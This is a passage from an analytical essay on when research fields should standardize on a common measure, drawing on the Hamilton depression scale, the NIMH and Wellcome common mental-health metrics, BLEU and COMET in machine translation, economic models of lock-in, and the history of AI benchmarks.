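1. Results accumulate. After two years, laboratories have published scores for 60 models, and the list is the easiest way to see how the field is progressing.
2. Newcomers have to report the same score. A team with a new model wants to show that it beats the other 60. Running them all on a different test would cost too much, and developers have withdrawn some of them.
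3. People build tools and habits around the test. Somebody writes a program that runs it with one command, developers use it to choose between versions of a model, and students learn to regard 5 points as a big improvement.
4. Reviewers and officials ask for it. When a paper leaves out the score, a reviewer suspects that the authors are hiding a bad result. A purchasing department adds the score to its forms.
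5. A better test arrives with no record. Its designers can show that it predicts real repair work more accurately, but they can't say how last year's models would have done, and nobody knows whether 55 percent is a good score.

Everyone in this story acts sensibly, even if nobody believes that the repair test is good. Researchers use formal models of lock-in to study when such choices trap a whole group. Children's mental-health services in Britain provide a real example of the first step. *Uses and Abuses of Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs)* explains that a network of these services recommended the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire partly because it already had national norms. Norms let a clinic estimate how much its treatment added. They are a good reason to choose a questionnaire, but a new one can't have norms until many people have answered it.

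### The Hamilton scale for depression

Max Hamilton published his depression scale in 1960. A clinician interviews the patient, rates 17 symptoms and adds up the points. *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder* lists eight symptoms scored from 0 to 4, including depressed mood and guilt, and nine scored from 0 to 2, including three about insomnia. A drug that only improved sleep could therefore lower a patient's total by up to 6 points, while one that only improved mood could lower it by at most 4.

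In 2004 Bagby and colleagues reviewed the research on the scale and challenged its status as the gold standard. *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* summarizes the review as finding that the scale met basic statistical requirements, but that its items were poorly designed and it measured several things at once. Two patients who both score 20 may therefore have little in common, and a 5-point drop can mean something different for each.

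Researchers had a better option within the scale. *Psychometric evaluation of the Major Depression Inventory (MDI) as depression severity scale* describes work that compared the items with experienced psychiatrists' overall judgments of how depressed patients were. The six most valid items were depressed mood, guilt, work and interests, slowed movement, anxiety and tiredness. A short version with only these items avoids the fifth step above, because anyone with the item-level results of an old trial can calculate the score without seeing the patients again.

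The full scale is still widely used anyway. In 2026 *Brain metabolic and network profiles characterized by comorbid depressive symptoms* called it the most commonly used clinical tool for evaluating depression. Researchers on psychedelic therapy, a newer field that could have started afresh, also commonly use it, according to *Methodological fragmentation and integration priorities in psychedelic-assisted therapy assessment*. But it does have a rival in the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, and *Hamilton depression rating scale and montgomery–asberg depression rating scale* lists them as the two most common rating scales.

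The Hamilton scale has survived partly because researchers use it to check other scales. *Screening and Assessment* even cites its role as the usual standard as evidence of its construct validity, which is circular. Checking new scales against Hamilton also penalizes improvement. If Hamilton scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the true severity of depression, a new scale that measured severity perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.7 with Hamilton scores. A worse scale that copied Hamilton's three insomnia items might reach 0.8 and look better.

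Criticism can also get lost when later papers cite it. *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping in Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy* used the Hamilton scale as its main measure and cited Bagby and colleagues as evidence that the scale's reliability and validity were adequate. Their review did find the basic properties acceptable, but the paper's description of the scale leaves out the review's criticism of the items. The description also reports internal consistency (how closely the items are related) ranging from 0.46 to 0.97, when researchers usually want at least 0.7.

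The scale's long use did not make results fully comparable either. *Screening and Assessment* lists versions with 6, 8, 17, 21, 24, 25, 27 and 36 items. Even the 17-item version varies. The points in the item list above add up to 50, but the same paper gives the maximum as 52. *Exploring Patient Empowerment in Major Depressive Disorder* describes a version that scores every symptom from 0 to 4, which would make the maximum 68. Psychiatrists had agreed more on the scale's name than on its procedure, so they had some of the drawbacks of a standard without all of the comparability.

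### Should funders require the same questionnaires?

In July 2020 two of the world's largest funders of mental-health research, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) and the British charity the Wellcome Trust, announced a common set of measures. The set includes the PHQ-9, in which adults answer nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, and the GAD-7, which has seven questions about anxiety. It also includes a scale for children and a measure of how well adults function in daily life. *Common metrics for mental health* (Dalzell, 2020) reported that the funders were strongly recommending the measures at first and would make them mandatory later.

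This closely matches early standardization, because researchers still disagree about what depression is. The funders' argument resembles the one for common AI tests. Miranda Wolpert of Wellcome, whom Dalzell quotes, argued that without common metrics scientists cannot know whether they are investigating the same thing. Wellcome's *Common metrics in mental health research* adds that common metrics will let researchers compare outcomes across studies more easily and, in time, combine the data.

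The problem was real. In *Prescribing measures*, the main critique of the policy, Patalay and Fried report that researchers had used more than 280 depression scales over the previous century. One review of 30 trials found 19 different outcome measures. If each trial had used only one, at most 66 of the 435 pairs of trials would have shared a measure. Some trials probably used several, so the overlap may have been greater, but anyone pooling the results would still have had to convert between scales.

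Patalay and Fried accept that standardization has benefits but object to requiring these particular questionnaires. Their most concrete objection is that the PHQ-9 was designed to screen for people who may be depressed, not to track patients during treatment, and that it may not measure the same thing in different groups. Researchers had seldom used the children's scale in some settings where they would now have to use it. For example, none of 81 school-based studies of preventing depression and anxiety had used it.

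They also worry about what the questionnaires leave out. Common depression scales together cover more than 50 symptoms, and the PHQ-9 covers nine. Those nine closely match the official American diagnostic criteria for major depression, which many researchers now doubt. Researchers who measure only these nine symptoms cannot discover that the criteria leave out something important, such as anger.

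They also consider two similar trials of a new treatment. If the trials use different scales and disagree, the difference in scales may be the reason, and a common scale would rule that out. But if both trials use the same scale and agree, nobody can tell whether the benefit depends on that scale. The scale might cover the symptoms that the treatment relieves and miss those that get worse. Campbell and Fiske's advice to measure each construct by several methods addresses this danger.

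The policy is less rigid than this argument might suggest. Wellcome requires one or more of the measures, depending on the study, and lets researchers add as many others as they like. The required measure doesn't have to be the main outcome, and Wellcome may grant exceptions. Patalay and Fried reply that extra scales are often impractical when time is short. That matters much more for a national survey with room for only ten mental health questions than for a trial that sees each patient for an hour.

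Wellcome also requires researchers to report each answer separately, which makes the policy easier to reverse. If two of the nine questions later prove misleading, researchers can drop them and rescore the old studies, although they can't recover answers to questions that nobody asked.

Patalay and Fried predicted that other funders and journals would adopt the measures so quickly that the decision would be hard to undo, and some of that has happened. CIHR's *Common Measures in Mental Health Research* describes a pilot in which Canada's health research agency expects funded teams to collect at least these measures. A presentation by Wellcome lists *JAMA Psychiatry* and *Lancet Psychiatry* among the members of the board behind the measures. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Availability of Common Data Elements* (2020) includes a later NIMH notice of its expectations among the related announcements.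 Useful measures would also spread this way, so the spread alone doesn't prove that anyone is locked in.

The complaint about tracking patients has some later support. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) lists the limited sensitivity of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 among the obstacles to detecting change over time. But DiMe promotes digital measures as an alternative or supplement, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of questionnaires. Better evidence would come from testing whether pooled studies that used the required measures gave more reliable answers about treatments than similar studies that didn't.

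### What BLEU counts

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, in 2002. It compares a machine's translation with a reference translation written by a person. Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the machine writes "The committee passed the new budget on Monday." BLEU looks up each word and each phrase of two, three or four words in the reference:

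| Length of phrase | Phrases in the machine's translation | Found in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 |
| 4 words | 5 | 2 |

The score is the fourth root of 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5, or about 0.59, which researchers would report as 59. If the machine had written "rejected" instead of "passed", reversing the meaning, the counts and the score would be the same. BLEU gives no credit for a synonym and penalizes a serious mistake no more than a harmless change.

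BLEU also penalizes short translations, because a machine could otherwise score highly by translating only the easy parts. For example, every phrase in the translation "the new budget on Monday" appears in the reference. But the translation has 5 words and the reference has 8, so BLEU multiplies the perfect score of 100 by e^(1 − 8/5), which gives 55.

Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating the BLEU score, so many chance differences in wording cancel out, but not if one kind of system regularly chooses different words from the human translator. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) suggests this may be why BLEU agreed poorly with human judgments in most years from 2006 to 2012. Some strong systems of that period used hand-written rules, and such systems tend to get low BLEU scores.

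Still, BLEU had advantages. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that it is easy to compute, works for any language and has left a valuable record of the field's progress. *Macro-Average* (2021) argues that it served researchers well when the hard part was getting machines to produce fluent sentences. Once neural networks could do that, the main concern became whether the sentences had the right meaning, which BLEU was less suited to measuring.

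### Why better measures didn't replace it

Translation researchers have long had evidence that some measures of translation quality work better than BLEU. Since 2007 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest in which people rate the output of many translation systems and the organizers check which measures agree best with the ratings. According to *Tangled up in BLEU*, other measures had beaten BLEU in every contest up to 2020.

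*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of them, and 74.3 percent used it with no other measure and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, that share rose to 82.1 percent. Researchers proposed at least 108 new measures over the decade, but 89 percent of these never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences surveyed, apart from the papers that proposed them.

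The survey found several ways a measure becomes permanent. Marie and colleagues think researchers ignored new measures because they wanted to compare their results with earlier work or felt they knew what a gain in BLEU meant. They also quote a reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another measure but not BLEU. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent of papers copied scores from earlier papers for comparison, a practice that had been rare before 2015.

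Many of those comparisons were unsound. When Marie and colleagues changed how they split the text into words and tidied the punctuation, the BLEU score of one Japanese-to-English system rose from 25.5 to 27.8, although its translations were the same. That 2.3-point gain is twice the gap between the two leading systems in that year's competition, which had BLEU scores of 26.6 and 25.5. On chrF, a rival measure that counts shared strings of characters instead of words, the two systems were almost level, with the one that had the lower BLEU score slightly ahead. Human judges also ranked that system first.

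In 2018, when BLEU had been in use for 16 years, Matt Post released SacreBLEU, a program that standardizes how BLEU is calculated and records the settings. Marie and colleagues found that its adoption was growing but still far from universal in 2020. As with the Hamilton scale, researchers used the same name for the measure long before they agreed on how to calculate it.

Libovický (2021), in *Machine Translation Weekly 85*, gives a more forgiving explanation. The first papers on neural translation reported such large improvements that they didn't need careful evaluation, and BLEU could probably detect those improvements as well as any other measure. Later researchers may have copied the format of these papers. The habit became harmful when researchers began claiming progress from a gain of a single BLEU point.

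People who needed good translations relied less on BLEU. The travel company Booking.com tested how the amount of training data affected its English-to-German system. Its paper *Toward a full-scale neural machine translation in production* (2017) reports that human judges clearly preferred the version trained on 10 million examples, but BLEU didn't show the difference. The researchers treated human ratings as their main measure.

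### How far translation research has moved on

Most machine translation papers published between 2020 and 2025 still used BLEU, although COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, had also become a major measure. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Order in the Evaluation Court*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers from those years. BLEU appeared in 87.4 percent of the papers on machine translation, and 26 percent included a human evaluation. The BLEU figure is a six-year average, so its share in 2025 may well have been lower.

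Human evaluation has probably become more common too, but by less than the headline figures suggest. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) found that 68 percent of translation papers from 2025 had no human evaluation, which they compare with more than 90 percent in the earlier survey. The 68 percent excludes 27 papers that they thought didn't need a human evaluation, and including those raises it to about 76 percent.

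COMET soon developed some of BLEU's problems. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that COMET scores depend on the software version and numerical precision, among other things, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. They released a program modelled on SacreBLEU to record these settings.

COMET's advantage over BLEU has also turned out to be less secure than it looked. In the 2022 and 2023 contests, as *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) reports, neural measures agreed with people better than BLEU did. The 2025 contest used harder texts and a wider range of languages. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give these results, where higher numbers mean closer agreement with human ratings:

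| Measure | How it works | Agreement on which system is better | Agreement on which translation of a passage is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Counts shared words and phrases | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| chrF | Counts shared strings of characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Neural network trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model asked for a rating | 0.849 | 0.489 |

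BLEU beat the version of COMET that was supposed to replace it. Lavie and colleagues call the strong results of the older measures surprising and say they need more analysis, but one of their checks suggests a possible cause. Some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on measures like COMET. When systems were selected to avoid this problem, COMET-22's agreement on which system is better rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU's barely changed, at 0.769, so COMET-22 no longer trailed it in comparing systems.

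A new test meant to replace a flawed AI benchmark will look better than it will be after the switch, because its early results come from a time when few developers are training for it, while the old benchmark's results come from a time when everyone was. To judge the new test fairly, researchers need to check it again once developers have started training for it.

The best current measures are large language models acting as judges. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a Tencent report, reproduces agreement scores from the 2026 contest. The leading official entry, based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.830, compared with 0.746 for the older chrF, 0.736 for COMET-22 and 0.725 for a variant of BLEU. The organizers calculated agreement differently from the year before, so these figures don't show how much any measure improved.

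No automatic measure can yet replace people everywhere. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three learned measures on translations from the 2025 competition and found that they matched people's preferences between passages only 56 to 58 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. On chemistry texts, which the measures hadn't been built for, *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2026) reports agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 with human ratings, while people agreed with each other at 0.96. Learned measures also cover at most a few hundred languages, as *Sentence-level Aggregation* points out, so BLEU and chrF remain useful for most of the world's languages.

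WMT now combines several kinds of measure. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) explains that the organizers do this because different kinds fail in different ways. They use the combined score only for a preliminary ranking and base the official ranking on human evaluation.

### Would these fields have done better without a common measure?

Depression research shows what would probably happen without a common measure, because much of the field already lacks one. With 19 measures in 30 trials, a reader often can't tell whether two treatments differ or only the scales do. If the Hamilton scale had never caught on, the early trials would probably have used an even wider variety of measures, and reviewers would have had less evidence about any one scale. Bagby and colleagues could review the Hamilton scale thoroughly because so many researchers had used it.

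The best clue to how translation research would have gone without BLEU comes from papers that use human evaluation. Zouhar and Kocmi found that researchers often invent their own procedure or don't describe it, so others can't reproduce the result. Without a shared metric, the field might have relied on small human studies like these, or each group might have promoted its own formula. Either would have made progress in the 2000s harder to follow. But someone might also have introduced a better common measure a few years later, and the historical record can't rule that out.

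Defenders of common measures can fairly say that both fields found the faults because so many people used the same instrument. But as in thermometry, the fields also needed outside evidence, which came from psychiatrists' overall judgments of patients and from human ratings of translations.

The defence also doesn't explain why so little changed once people knew about BLEU's flaws. Researchers had published criticism of BLEU by 2006, yet reliance on BLEU alone was still increasing in 2020. The effort of switching can't have been the main reason, because SacreBLEU calculates chrF as well as BLEU, and a researcher who has saved a system's translations can easily score them again. But one researcher couldn't change what reviewers expected or replace the BLEU scores in other teams' old papers.

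## When a research community should settle on one method

A translation researcher who stopped using BLEU while others kept it risked annoying reviewers, but nobody would have lost much if everyone had stopped together. Economists have modeled this problem since the 1980s, mostly for products such as telephones and computers that are worth more when many people use the same kind. Their models help show when a field should commit to a common test, as long as the assumptions fit that field.

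### Why nobody wants to switch first

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when a better one is available. Firms that all want the same thing and have complete information about each other will switch, but if their information is incomplete, they may stay with the inferior standard, an outcome Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia".

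An invented example shows why. Two laboratories use the repair test, and somebody publishes a better one. Each laboratory's benefit depends on what both of them do:

| | The other uses the repair test | The other uses the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the repair test | 4 | 2 |
| Uses the new test | 1 | 6 |

Suppose laboratory A knows that these numbers also hold for B. If A switches, B gets 6 by following and 2 by staying, so B will follow. A can predict this, so it switches and gets 6 instead of 4.

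Suppose A isn't sure that B likes the new test, perhaps because B's models do well on the old one. If the chance that B follows is *q*, A expects 6*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) from switching. That is more than the 4 it gets from staying only if *q* is above 60 percent. At 50 percent, A expects 3.5 from switching, so it stays. B may have the same doubt about A, in which case both keep a test they would like to drop. Each also has a reason to let the other switch first, because following is safer than leading.

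AI laboratories and institutes talk to each other, which can help. But a developer whose models lead on the old test has a motive to find fault with the new one, so the others can't take its objections at face value.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models a gradual switch from a standard that already has users. Those who switch early bear a disproportionate share of the burden, because few others are compatible with them at first. The model also allows the opposite mistake, "excess momentum", in which a new standard takes over and strands the people who had invested in the old one. AI may be more prone to this than psychiatry. A developer with a new model has good reason to prefer a new benchmark on which it stands out, and each change of benchmark leaves older scores that can't be compared with the latest ones.

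Some economists are less worried about lock-in. Spulber (2008) recalls that the European Commission predicted Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its rivals and was badly wrong. This is a reason not to assume that every popular test will become permanent, though one failed forecast doesn't show that lock-in is rare.

A laboratory can also avoid the choice. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, list four ways to make products work together: users can choose separately, negotiate in a standards body, follow a leader, or use converters or several standards at once. In AI evaluation, score linking acts as a converter, and a laboratory can use two standards by running both tests. In the example, running both would give A 4 if B stays and 6 if B switches, minus the cost of the extra run. At even odds, that beats staying if the extra run costs less than 1. Inertia should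 therefore be weaker for cheap tests, such as multiple-choice benchmarks, than for long agent tasks or laboratory trials.

### The best time to act is when least is known

The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. His *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, written in the mid-1980s, explained how a small early lead can grow. People who use a technology find its flaws, makers fix them, and the improved version attracts more users. Public policy can therefore change the outcome most easily near the start, but at that stage it is also very uncertain what the rival systems will be able to do and what users will want from them. David warned that a premature standard could close off research into still other alternatives.

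Waiting also has a risk, because a de facto standard may form in the meantime and later turn out to be a poor one. If a standards body declines to choose an AI benchmark, whichever one developers use in their product announcements may become the standard.

*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) advises keeping options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and using the time to learn more. How long to wait depends on how fast knowledge is improving. If researchers will learn little about a test in the next three years, a three-year delay has serious drawbacks and almost no benefit.

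David also notes that the people who start a bad standard usually act sensibly. The Remington engineers who finished the first commercially successful typewriter did not imagine touch-typing manuals, and neither group behind the rival home video formats foresaw how much rented films would matter. Similarly, the makers of a benchmark may choose a good design for comparing this year's models without knowing that a regulator will later set a pass mark for it, which they could not have predicted by understanding the test better.

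Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this work, dispute the QWERTY story and doubt that lock-in often causes serious losses. David replies that large losses are hard to see because people keep patching the systems they are stuck with. Just before 2000, for example, programmers had to repair old software that would have failed when the date changed, but the repair might have been trivial if the software had used different data formats. SacreBLEU, the program that made BLEU scores reproducible, was a useful patch of this kind, though a better start would have made some of that work unnecessary. But almost any maintenance can be counted as a hidden loss from an old mistake, so anyone who makes David's argument has to show that the alternative would have needed less patching.

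### Who pays to improve a shared test?

A common standard also affects how hard people work to improve it. Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, a draft of their 2014 journal article, study two firms that can agree on a standard now or later. In each period, each firm decides how much to spend on research that might improve its technology. If the firms share a standard, either firm's success benefits both, so each is tempted to leave the research to the other.

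A simplified version with one round of research shows the size of the effect. Suppose that an improvement is worth 1 to each firm, and that a firm pays ½*p*² for a chance *p* of making it. Under a common standard, a firm's own success matters only if the other fails, and each firm settles on a 50 percent chance. With separate standards, the firms still agree on a common one after somebody succeeds, but a sole winner can bargain for a better deal. If the winner gets an extra 0.2 at the loser's expense, each firm tries harder:

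| | Each firm's chance of success | Chance that at least one succeeds | Each firm's expected gain after research costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard from the start | 50% | 75% | 0.625 |
| Separate at first, small prize for winning (0.2) | 60% | 84% | 0.660 |
| Separate at first, large prize for winning (0.8) | 90% | 99% | 0.585 |

With the small prize, both firms do better by waiting, as long as incompatibility in the meantime costs each of them less than 0.035. With the large prize, they spend too much trying to beat each other. This illustrates Cabral and Salant's main result, that firms will put off a common standard if the short-term loss from doing so is small and the leader doesn't earn much more than the laggard.

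Mobile telephones inspired the model. Cabral and Kretschmer (2006) write in *Standards Battles and Public Policy* that the European Commission was mainly concerned with standardizing early. Europe required every operator to use one second-generation system, GSM. The United States let operators choose, and at one point had four systems with almost nationwide coverage. One of the four, CDMA, could usually fit more calls than GSM into the same part of the radio spectrum. According to Cabral and Salant, Europe then adopted a third-generation system that was a variation on CDMA's successor. Europe thus benefited from a technology that its own rule would have kept out of its second-generation networks.

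This history supports late standardization, but Europe benefited from GSM in the meantime. Equipment makers had a larger market and lower costs, and anecdotal evidence suggests coverage was better than in North America. Cabral and Salant say neither theory nor statistical evidence settles whether the European policy was right.

The model fits AI evaluation only in part. It assumes that a common standard is permanent and that firms improve a technology to earn more from it. Many AI tests come from universities and public institutes, where the reward is mostly reputation. A researcher can become well known for a new benchmark but gets little credit for correcting 40 answer keys in an old one, so shared tests may go unrepaired for much the same reason as in the model. A government institute could solve that by paying for the upkeep, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it built Inspect.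 Public money would do less to encourage people to invent a replacement for the official test, because they would also need to expect somebody to use the replacement.

### Fix the method now or wait three years?

A simple calculation can compare the harm of choosing a method too early with the harm of waiting. Suppose that a sound common method benefits a field by 10 units a year, an unsound one harms it by 5 units a year through wrong conclusions, and having no common method gives it 0. Suppose also that today's method has an even chance of being unsound. Whatever the field does, researchers will know after three years whether the method is sound, and by then they will have a sound replacement if they need one.

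A field that fixes the method now gets 10 or loses 5 each year, which averages 2.5, or 7.5 over the three years. If the method proves sound, both policies are worth the same from then on. If it proves unsound, a field that waited adopts the replacement at once. A field that fixed the old method has to pay for the revision, and until it finishes, it loses 5 a year when it could be gaining 10. So each year of delay costs 15:

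Advantage of fixing now = 7.5 − ½ × (cost of revision + 15 × years of delay)

If revision costs 2, the two policies do equally well when the delay is 6.5 / 7.5 years, or about 10 months. A field that can revise in six months comes out 2.75 ahead by fixing a method now, and one that takes two years ends up 8.5 behind. Doubling the cost of revision to 4 shortens the acceptable delay only to about 9 months, so the cost matters much less than the delay. That software is easy to rewrite is therefore not much of a reason to fix a method early unless people also adopt the new version quickly.

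The answer is very sensitive to how likely the method is to be unsound:

| Chance that today's method is unsound | Longest delay in revising at which fixing now still pays |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4 years and 10 months |
| 40% | 1 year and 10 months |
| 50% | 10 months |
| 60% | 2 months |
| 67% or more | Never pays |

In real fields, researchers rarely know this chance to within 10 percentage points, so two people who agree on everything else could reach opposite conclusions because one puts it at 40 percent and the other at 60.

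The assumption that waiting is worth nothing also favours early standards. Laboratories that use different tests still learn something, especially if they publish their settings and item-level results. If what they learn is worth 2 a year, waiting is worth 6 over the three years, and the acceptable delay at even odds falls from 10 months to less than one month. If it is worth 2.5 a year or more, fixing the method early is never the better choice. A common procedure should therefore be compared with separate procedures that have good shared records. Supporters of early standards often compare it instead with a field in which nobody can tell what anybody else did, which makes their case look stronger.

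### What if the standard changes how soon the truth comes out?

The calculation also assumes that researchers will discover the method's faults after three years under either policy. But the main dispute is whether researchers find a method's faults faster or more slowly when they all use it.

If fixing the method changes the date of discovery, then at even odds and with a revision cost of 2, the advantage of fixing now becomes:

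10 × (years to discovery if the field waits) − 7.5 × (years to discovery under the standard + years of delay in revising) − 1

A month's delay in discovering the fault does as much harm as a month's delay in revising the method. If a field that waits would learn in three years whether the method is sound, researchers must replace an unsound standard within about 3 years and 10 months of its adoption for early adoption to break even. If the standard speeds up discovery, so that they find the fault after two years, they can spend 22 months on the revision and still break even. If it slows discovery to four years, early adoption is worse than waiting even if the revision is instant.

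Waiting can also slow discovery. Without comparable results, a field might take five years to learn whether its method is sound. In that case, settling on a method early would be the better policy unless an unsound standard lasted more than six and a half years. So the argument that waiting for validity is circular can be strong, though it is weaker where one team can run a validity study by itself, as Desai and colleagues did.

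On these numbers, a field with a common method should probably also pay somebody to keep using a different one. Suppose an unsound standard would last five years without a rival but three and a half with one, because researchers would notice disagreements sooner and have a replacement partly built. At even odds, ending the standard a year and a half sooner is worth 7.5 × 1.5, or about 11, while keeping the rival test for three and a half years at 1 a year costs 3.5.

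### Can sharing results lead everyone to the wrong answer?

Philosophers of science have models of how communities choose between methods. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) summarizes Kevin Zollman's 2007 result that more closely connected communities reach agreement faster, but less connected ones are more likely to agree on the right answer.

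Suppose ten laboratories each try a new grading method on 10 hard cases. Their present method gets half of such cases right. The new one would get 52 percent right in the long run, but nobody knows that yet. Laboratories drop the new method if it gets fewer than half right in the results they have seen.

If the laboratories pool their results, they all see the same 100 cases. There is a 31 percent chance that the new method gets fewer than 50 right, in which case all ten laboratories drop it and never produce the results that would show they were wrong. If each laboratory sees only its own 10 cases, about a third will drop the method, but the chance that all ten drop it is less than 1 in 50,000. The others keep using it and can eventually convince the rest. That takes longer, and in the meantime some laboratories are using the worse method.

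The danger shrinks quickly if the new method is clearly better or the studies are larger:

| Cases the new method gets right in the long run | Cases per laboratory | Chance that all ten drop it after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 10 | 31% |
| 52% | 100 | 10% |
| 60% | 10 | 2% |
| 60% | 100 | Almost zero |

So secrecy helps mainly when the evidence is thin and the methods are almost equally good, which is also when the wrong choice does less harm per case. Even then, it would have been better to pool everything and have two laboratories keep testing the new method, since the mistake came from all of them abandoning it. For AI evaluation, this is an argument for sharing logs and results freely while being slow to require a single procedure.

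Some AI comparisons look like the top row. Agent tests are expensive, laboratories often run them only once, and a better scaffold or grader may improve a result by only a few points. A new test of a rare but dangerous behaviour could have even less evidence behind it.

### How benchmarks changed machine learning

Machine learning is the best field for checking these models because it adopted a common way of judging research decades ago. Lotfi and colleagues describe AI from 1956 until the late 1980s as having many competing theories of intelligence and no shared way to measure progress. Excitement repeatedly gave way to disappointment and funding cuts. The US defence research agency DARPA then promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which researchers work on the same data and a program scores their systems on examples held back for testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*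 (2025) credits DARPA's money and authority with making this the norm, and says the framework helped move AI from hand-written rules to machine learning.

There is a good case that the framework sped up the field. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was a lot of stigma around deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. He thinks it took striking results on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that everybody understood, to start changing people's minds, and that acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. This is a problem for critics of common methods, because a shared test gave an unpopular group a way to prove its case to people who didn't believe in its ideas.

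After that success, the range of methods narrowed. Bernard Koch and David Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture" in a 2024 paper. According to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they note that several approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded rapidly after the deep learning boom around 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward accuracy, which deep learning can reliably improve with more data and computing power. When only a record score earns a prestigious publication, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

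The older approaches may also have faded because deep learning worked better. A field that drops weaker methods is doing what it should. To show that benchmarks did harm, critics need examples of good ideas that scored badly, and Lotfi and colleagues offer several:

- In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers followed them. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI.
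- Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech and text, in 1997. Other researchers paid it little attention for about a decade, and it later powered voice assistants.
- Researchers tried translating with neural networks in 1997, but the approach didn't win on benchmarks until the mid-2010s.

Every one of these ideas succeeded in the end, so they show at most that benchmarks can delay a good idea. Benchmarks may not have caused all of the delay, either. Neural translation needed more data and faster chips than anyone had in 1997, and its low scores were probably an accurate measure of how well it worked then. It would have been a mistake to conclude from those scores that it would never work well. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmark results eventually vindicated neural translation, and that nobody can observe the ideas that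 died. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species because they can't tell which will matter.

They also cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers that found the variety of topics had stopped growing. This evidence is better because it doesn't depend on picking famous cases, but they acknowledge that the cost of computing and the influence of large companies could also explain the finding. Comparing subfields that adopted benchmarks early with similar ones that adopted them late would be more informative.

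Neural networks survived their unpopular years because a few researchers kept working on them regardless of the scores, just as the two laboratories carry on with the new grading method. Lotfi and colleagues want institutions to make this easier. For example, a conference could rank papers once by novelty and once by benchmark results, and accept the top papers from both lists. They would also protect unproven work for a limited time and then check what came of it. They admit that some of the money spent on this protection would go to ideas that deserved to fail.

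### One benchmark or the whole habit of benchmarking

These examples concern research on AI systems. Research on evaluation could narrow differently. AI benchmarks are easier to replace than the Hamilton scale, but Lotfi and colleagues observe that when models reach the top of one benchmark, researchers usually build another without questioning whether benchmarks are the right way to judge systems. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) makes a similar complaint and adds that which model wins often depends more on the choice of test set than on the merits of the method. A field can therefore change its tests every year and still be locked in to fixed questions, automatic scoring and a single ranking.

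This matters more for safety than for ability. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks worked well for questions such as whether a photograph contains a bird, because the answer doesn't depend on who is judging. Whether a system is safe or aligned with human values depends on standards that people have to work out together and still dispute. After decades of using ability tests, researchers have some confidence that higher scores accompany real progress, but they have no such record for refusal rates or bias scores.

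The contrast is a little too simple. Counting how often a model helps someone make a weapon requires no theory of human values, and "reasoning" is a disputed idea too. But the contrast fits Desai and colleagues' finding that safety tests with the same aim often give conflicting results, whereas ability tests mostly don't. In the decision example, that would put many safety tests nearer the 60 percent row than the 25 percent row. A field that settled on such a test now would have about two months to replace it after discovering the fault, compared with almost five years for an ability test that was probably sound.

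## What it costs to revise a software test and a physical one

In the decision example, a slow revision did far more harm than an expensive one. AI tests are software, so a laboratory can rewrite one and send it to everybody within a day, which is impossible with a crash-test dummy. Supporters of early standards can cite this advantage, but a revision also involves old models, paid experts, rival developers and sometimes legislators, and easy editing does little to speed up those parts of the work.

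### Eight kinds of work

Suppose the institute wants to replace the short programs in the repair test with large ones, while a road-safety agency wants to replace its crash-test dummy, a model of the human body fitted with sensors, with a more lifelike one. Each could face eight jobs:

| Job | Repair test | Crash test |
|---|---|---|
| Change the test | Write new tasks and grading scripts | Design and build dummies for every laboratory |
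| Validate it again | Check that scores predict real repair work | Check that sensor readings predict real injuries |
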